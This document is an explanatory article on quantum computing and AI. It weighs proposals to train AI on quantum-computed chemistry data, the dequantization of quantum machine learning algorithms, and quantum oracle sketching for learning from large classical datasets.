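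Chen and Troyer propose using quantum computers to produce data of the highest accuracy, and training AI models to predict such results with a fraction of the computation. Developers would first train the models on classical data, then fine-tune them "with a few results from quantum computers." The models would then run on ordinary laptops.

The quantum part would need hundreds to thousands of logical qubits with an error rate of about one in 10^15 operations. At hundreds of physical qubits per logical qubit, that is about a million physical qubits. Chen and Troyer think computers with low enough error rates "could be possible within a decade." Some problems may not need an error rate that low. The newest cofactor algorithm applies 3.4 × 10^8 gates to about 1,100 logical qubits, so by a rough count an error rate of 10^-12 would be low enough.

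Their precedent is a project in 2023 and 2024 in which Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million potential battery materials. AI models reduced the list to 500,000 stable materials and then to 800 promising ones in less than a week. Chen and Troyer say this would have taken about 20 years by traditional methods. The laboratory then spent about nine months making and testing one of the materials, an electrolyte with 70% less lithium than conventional designs. The project shows that AI can replace slow calculations at this scale, but not that quantum data would have improved the result.

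The quantum computer would be too slow to do the screening itself. At 1.1 hours per calculation, Google's hypothetical machine would get through about 8,000 structures a year, so 32 million would take about 4,000 years. The plan therefore depends on using a small number of very accurate results to improve predictions for many other molecules. Chen and Troyer expect this to work but offer no test of it.

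The idea predates the current enthusiasm for AI. In 2016, Reiher and colleagues suggested using quantum results to improve density functional theory, which could then screen large numbers of structures. The idea also fits Troyer's 2015 remark that quantum machine learning would be most useful for quantum data, except that the learning would now be classical.

Chen and Troyer go too far when they write that AI trained on quantum data could greatly improve results "anywhere AI is already in use." Taken literally, that would include translation and image recognition, which don't depend on accurate electron energies. Their examples are catalysts, plastics, batteries and drugs, so they probably meant chemistry and materials science. Even there the benefit would be uneven. They acknowledge that the usual approximations work in many cases, and Lee and colleagues note that many biological molecules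 are relatively easy for accurate classical methods. Better data should help most with materials whose electrons interact strongly, such as metal-based catalysts and high-temperature superconductors.

The quantum computer's energies would be "quantum-accurate" only for a simplified model of the cofactor, with 54 or 76 orbitals. To get closer to the real cofactor, Zhai and colleagues had to go up to 404 orbitals and simulate the motion of the surrounding protein, using less accurate methods. An AI model trained on exact energies for the simplified problem would still need corrections for the extra orbitals and the protein's motion from another source.

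### Could AI do without the quantum computer?

Zhai and colleagues propose nearly the same plan as Chen and Troyer, but with accurate data from classical computers. They suggest combining this data with machine learning to study how nitrogenase works. If classical methods keep improving at this rate, they could provide much of the training data before a large enough quantum computer exists.

AI can also be applied directly to the electron problem. A neural network can take an arrangement of electrons as input and output that arrangement's amplitude in the superposition. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the resulting energy as low as possible. The network learns from the equations of quantum physics and needs no dataset, so Troyer's remark that AI models are never better than their training data doesn't apply to it. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated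 Electronic Structure* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on clusters of iron and sulfur. Koh and colleagues cite a later calculation on the cofactor that combined a network from the same family with a random-sampling method and took 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes.

Classical methods can be wrong without any warning, which is one good reason to want quantum data anyway. When Koh and colleagues checked published energies for P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, some were up to 20 kilocalories per mole too high. They found that this kind of calculation can settle on the wrong state and still pass the usual tests. An AI model trained on such numbers would reproduce the errors. However, other classical methods exposed the problem, and a quantum computer starting from the wrong state would almost never have found the right energy.

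*Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, an essay on the physics blog Quantum Frontiers, makes a broader case for Troyer's approach. It suggests that AI can't yet predict the behavior of strongly interacting electrons mainly because it lacks training data, and that a quantum computer may be the only feasible way to get accurate data in abundance. Classical AI could then make the predictions, unless nature contains patterns too complex for it to learn even from good data. An abundance of data is much more than the "few results" that Chen and Troyer hope for, and at 8,000 calculations a year, producing it would take many machines.

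Small experiments already combine quantum computing and AI. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), quantum hardware picks out likely electron arrangements for another metal cluster in nitrogenase, and a transformer corrects and completes them. The transformer also needed substantial classical computing, about 7,200 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

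Chen also worked on an experiment closer to the essay's proposal. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, Provazza, Knitter and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on measurements from a quantum computer for a reaction with a nickel catalyst. Hardware noise made the standard analysis of these measurements qualitatively wrong, but with the transformer they recovered the method's noise-free energies to within statistical error. They estimate that it reduced the classical computation needed by about 99%. But their network represents the electrons in this one reaction, whereas Chen and Troyer's plan needs a model that can predict the energies of molecules outside its training data.

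## Has anyone found a way for quantum computers to learn from large classical datasets?

Chen and Troyer's plan relies on quantum data, but most data people want to learn from are classical. The strongest result so far for classical data comes from *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, which Haimeng Zhao of Caltech and colleagues, several of them at Google, published in April 2026 and have since revised. Their method can train simple models with exponentially less memory than a classical computer needs, but they haven't proved that it saves any time on a fixed dataset.

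### Speedups that classical algorithms caught up with

Earlier hopes were based mainly on the exponential speedup of HHL, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd's 2009 algorithm for solving linear equations. The algorithm needs its input in superposition, and it outputs a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the N numbers in the solution. Measuring that state gives the position of only one number, and larger numbers are more likely to be picked. Getting the full solution therefore takes at least about N runs, which eliminates the exponential speedup.

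Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash proposed using quantum computers to recommend products to customers, which seemed to get around the output problem. The input is a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Tastes tend to follow a limited number of patterns, so an approximation built from the main patterns can fill in the missing entries. Given QRAM, the quantum algorithm prepares a state that represents one customer's predicted preferences, and a single measurement returns a product the customer will probably like. The running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

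In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, found a classical algorithm that comes close. QRAM lets a quantum computer turn a row of the table into a state, and measuring that state picks an entry with a probability proportional to its square. An ordinary data structure can give a classical computer comparable access to the data by picking entries in the same way. Tang's algorithm samples rows and columns like this to build a much smaller table with nearly the same main patterns, then makes its recommendations from that. The running time no longer depends directly on the size of the full table, so the exponential gap disappears. Researchers call this "dequantization" and have since done it for many other quantum machine learning algorithms.

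Quantum algorithms still have a polynomial advantage over dequantized ones. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) express this advantage in terms of ρ, whose square is roughly the number of independent patterns in the table. For well-behaved linear equations, quantum algorithms look up the data about ρ times and the best dequantized ones about ρ⁴ times. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that in the worst case no classical algorithm with this kind of access can do much better than ρ⁴ lookups. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof.

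A fourth-power speedup is large enough to be practical by the standard of Troyer's 2023 paper, but this one doesn't count loading the data. At the speeds in that paper, and counting each lookup as one multiplication, the quantum computer would overtake the classical chip at a ρ of about 3,700, after less than a second. At that ρ, the tables in the proof would have on the order of 10^14 entries. Loading them at 1 Gbit/s would take more than a month, and storing them would require hundreds of thousands of the QRAM wafers that Jain and colleagues describe.

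Other gaps of this size have turned out to be temporary. Quantum algorithms for semidefinite programs, a broad class of optimization problems, also seemed to have a fourth-power speedup. In September, *Solving Sparse SDPs in Sublinear Time* (Vasconcelos, 2026) showed that a classical algorithm can reuse samples as the quantum one does. For problems with mostly empty tables and moderate accuracy, that leaves at most a quadratic speedup. Troyer described this pattern to Russell in 2021.

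### How quantum oracle sketching works

Zhao and colleagues do without QRAM. Suppose that each of N items has a label, 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need an oracle that flips the sign of every item labeled 1, for all N items in superposition, but the computer only ever receives one random item and its label at a time. Quantum oracle sketching builds up the sign flips gradually:

1. The computer holds a superposition of all N items, which takes about log₂ N qubits.
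2. When an item labeled 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle and leaves the others alone. For an item labeled 0 it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample. The rotation stays in the quantum state.
4. After M samples, each item has come up about M/N times. Each rotation is 180 × N/M degrees, so together they come to about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip.

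With 1,000 items and a million samples, each rotation is 0.18 degrees. An item comes up about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so its total rotation is usually within about 6 degrees of the correct value.

This randomness could have ruined the method. With quantum operations in general, the error would be about N²/M, so one oracle call would take about N² samples and cancel out any advantage. Zhao and colleagues noticed that rotations of different items don't disturb one another, which brings the error down to about N/M. An algorithm that makes Q calls and tolerates a total error of ε can allow each call an error of only ε/Q, so each call needs about N × Q/ε fresh samples. For all the calls together,

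samples needed ≈ N × Q² / ε

Ten times as many calls therefore require 100 times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can improve on this scaling. They also extended the method to vectors and to tables with few nonzero entries, so algorithms like HHL can run on a stream of data.

They extract the output with classical shadows, a technique that measures many copies of a state in randomly chosen ways and keeps a short classical record of the results. An ordinary computer can later use this record to estimate many properties of the state. A classifier depends on the sign of its score, which the usual version of the technique loses, so they added an interference step that preserves the sign. The result is a small classical model that can label any number of new examples, as long as each has few nonzero features.

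### The classification theorem

The theorem concerns records with a very large number of features, D, of which only a few are nonzero in any one record. A film review, for example, uses a small part of the vocabulary. The theorem also assumes that a linear rule, which gives each feature a weight and adds them up, clearly separates two classes. A quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can then learn from random samples to label new records. To predict equally well from the same number of samples, a classical machine needs memory almost proportional to D, even with unlimited computing time. A similar theorem covers principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

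Zhao and colleagues prove that classical machines need this much memory by counting the information a machine can carry forward. In their hard cases, the data come in blocks of about N noisy samples, and a machine has to combine information from different blocks to learn anything useful. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, or S × M/N bits over M samples. If the problem takes Q_C oracle calls classically, S × M/N has to be at least about Q_C. The quantum computer uses about N × Q² samples, so a classical machine given the same number needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory.

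With a quadratic speedup, Q_C equals Q² and the bound is useless, so quadratic speedups fail here too, though not because of slow gates. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on Forrelation, the problem of deciding whether one function closely matches a mathematical transform of another. A quantum computer needs only a few calls to solve it, while a classical one needs almost N.

How far this applies to ordinary data is less clear. *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (Bouland, Ding and Jain, 2026) points out that the classical lower bound requires samples that arrive in specially structured blocks rather than in a uniformly random order. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) discusses a graph problem where the order matters a great deal. Quantum computers have an exponential memory advantage on it when an adversary chooses the order of the data, but in random order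 a classical algorithm does as well with very little memory.

Bouland and colleagues proved an exponential memory advantage for data in random order, so the special order isn't always necessary. But their problem comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, not machine learning, and involves finding a solution that meets many conditions rather than answering a yes-or-no question. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI proof announced in November rules out any exponential saving in oracle calls for yes-or-no questions about completely random data. He adds that the result doesn't affect problems with suitable structure, such as Forrelation.

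Zhao and colleagues answer the worry about special cases by noting that their quantum algorithm works on any dataset that meets the theorem's conditions. To match it, a classical algorithm would have to handle the hard cases too. They are right, but a classical algorithm that works only on film reviews is enough for someone who wants to sort film reviews.

### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested real data. They used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity measurements from about 68,000 blood cells, and later added newsgroup posts and a drug discovery dataset. For each, they compared how much memory different methods need to reach a given accuracy. They report that their method would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. Counting each qubit as one stored number, they put this at 10,000 to a million times less memory than the classical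 machines need.

The number of qubits grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. By their formula, a table of 100,000 records with 100,000 features each would take 51 qubits if no row or column has more than 1,000 nonzero entries. A table with 1,000 times as many records and 1,000 times as many features would take 71 under the same limit. A standard classical method that reads the data as a stream stores one weight per feature, so its memory would grow from 100,000 numbers to 100 million.

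Their comparison with classical methods was reasonably careful. The main one, feature hashing, saves memory by merging features at random. They also tested two methods that learn which features matter and store those exactly. The better one improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes, but by only 0.2 points at the largest. They left methods tailored to a particular dataset for future work.

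But the amounts of memory are tiny. The streaming methods needed more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum method's accuracy on the film reviews and blood cells, and 10,000 numbers take up 40 kilobytes at four bytes each. Even 60 million numbers, a million for each of the quantum method's 60 logical qubits, would take up only 240 megabytes, which fits on a phone. The 60 logical qubits would require thousands of physical qubits, along with classical electronics to correct their errors.

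Nobody has run the quantum algorithm in this comparison. Today's classical computers can't simulate such deep circuits on 60 qubits, so Zhao and colleagues relied on their proof that the algorithm converges to the exact solution, and calculated that solution on ordinary hardware. Their results show what a perfect quantum computer would achieve after enough samples, but not how long it would take.

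The method could take a very long time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simple estimate from their theory requires an impractical number of samples. If the signal separating the classes is as weak as one part in 10,000, their example implies roughly 100 million passes through the data, while the classical methods settled within tens of passes. For 100,000 records, that is 10^13 samples, which would take about three years at 10 microseconds each, the time for a single gate in Troyer's 2023 paper. Zhao and colleagues expect such estimates to be too pessimistic, because a classifier can give the right label without a very accurate calculation, but they haven't yet measured by how much.

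### How much of Troyer's objection survives?

Troyer's 2015 point about reading the data still holds, because oracle sketching needs at least about N samples, and usually many more. Zhao and colleagues accept that a classical computer with enough memory for the whole dataset would run in comparable time in theory and may be faster in practice, because its gates are faster.

His broader claim, that large classical datasets are a poor fit for quantum computers, is now weaker. The 2023 paper compares running times and data rates but leaves out the possibility that a quantum computer could be worth using because it needs less memory. Zhao and colleagues also prove a quantum advantage in time for data whose patterns keep changing. A classical machine with too little memory can't gather enough information before the patterns change, and it needs vastly more samples than a quantum computer.

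The difficulty is that classical memory is cheap and quantum gates are slow. A linear classifier with a trillion features needs about 4 terabytes for its weights, which a large server can hold. With a quadrillion features it needs 4 petabytes, about as much as the largest supercomputers have, so a quantum computer's much smaller memory requirement would start to be attractive. But the quantum computer would have to make at least about 10^15 small rotations, which would take about 300 years at 10 microseconds each. If gates were 100 times faster and 100 rotations could be done at a time, it would take 12 days. Zhao and colleagues think many of the rotations could be done in parallel, because the order of most of them doesn't matter.

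Their favorite example also has a problem with reading speed. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao suggests using the method at particle colliders, which produce far more data than anyone can store. The Large Hadron Collider generates petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000, so it is a good case for saving memory. But even one petabyte an hour is about 2,200 times as much as the quantum computer in Troyer's 2023 paper could read with its 10,000 logical qubits. A computer with 60 logical qubits would be even slower, while the classical chip in that paper could keep up.

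Zhao also writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would take "universe-scale datasets and processing time." This requirement matters as much as the claim, because the reading limit still applies.

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) also describes engineering obstacles. The quantum state has to survive while the samples stream in, and each sample has to control a computation already under way, whereas users of today's quantum computers usually submit a finished circuit and wait for the result. Markidis tried preparing the circuits in advance for a task that matches related DNA sequences. Relatively few samples were enough, but the circuits were still too deep for current devices, and preparing them in advance gives up the guaranteed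 memory saving.

Hardware may improve quickly, and Zhao expects computers that could run these applications in the near future, probably before any that can break codes. The newsletter article *quantum advantage on classical data* is more cautious, quoting a late 2025 paper in which Ryan Babbush, Jarrod McClean and others at Google write that a practical advantage in the foreseeable future "likely requires super-quadratic speedups." Troyer says much the same. Babbush and McClean also coauthored the oracle sketching paper, so its memory result is compatible with Troyer's view of speedups.

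For AI, the main limitation is that the theorems Zhao and colleagues prove cover linear classifiers and principal component analysis, not neural networks. They motivate their work partly by noting that large language models have grown 410-fold every two years while memory capacity has only doubled, but much of the memory those models need holds neural network weights. Zhao acknowledges in Quantum Frontiers that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for language models, and compares quantum machine learning today to the period before deep learning, when linear methods dominated. The comparison is encouraging but a little generous, since those methods were already useful on the computers of their time.
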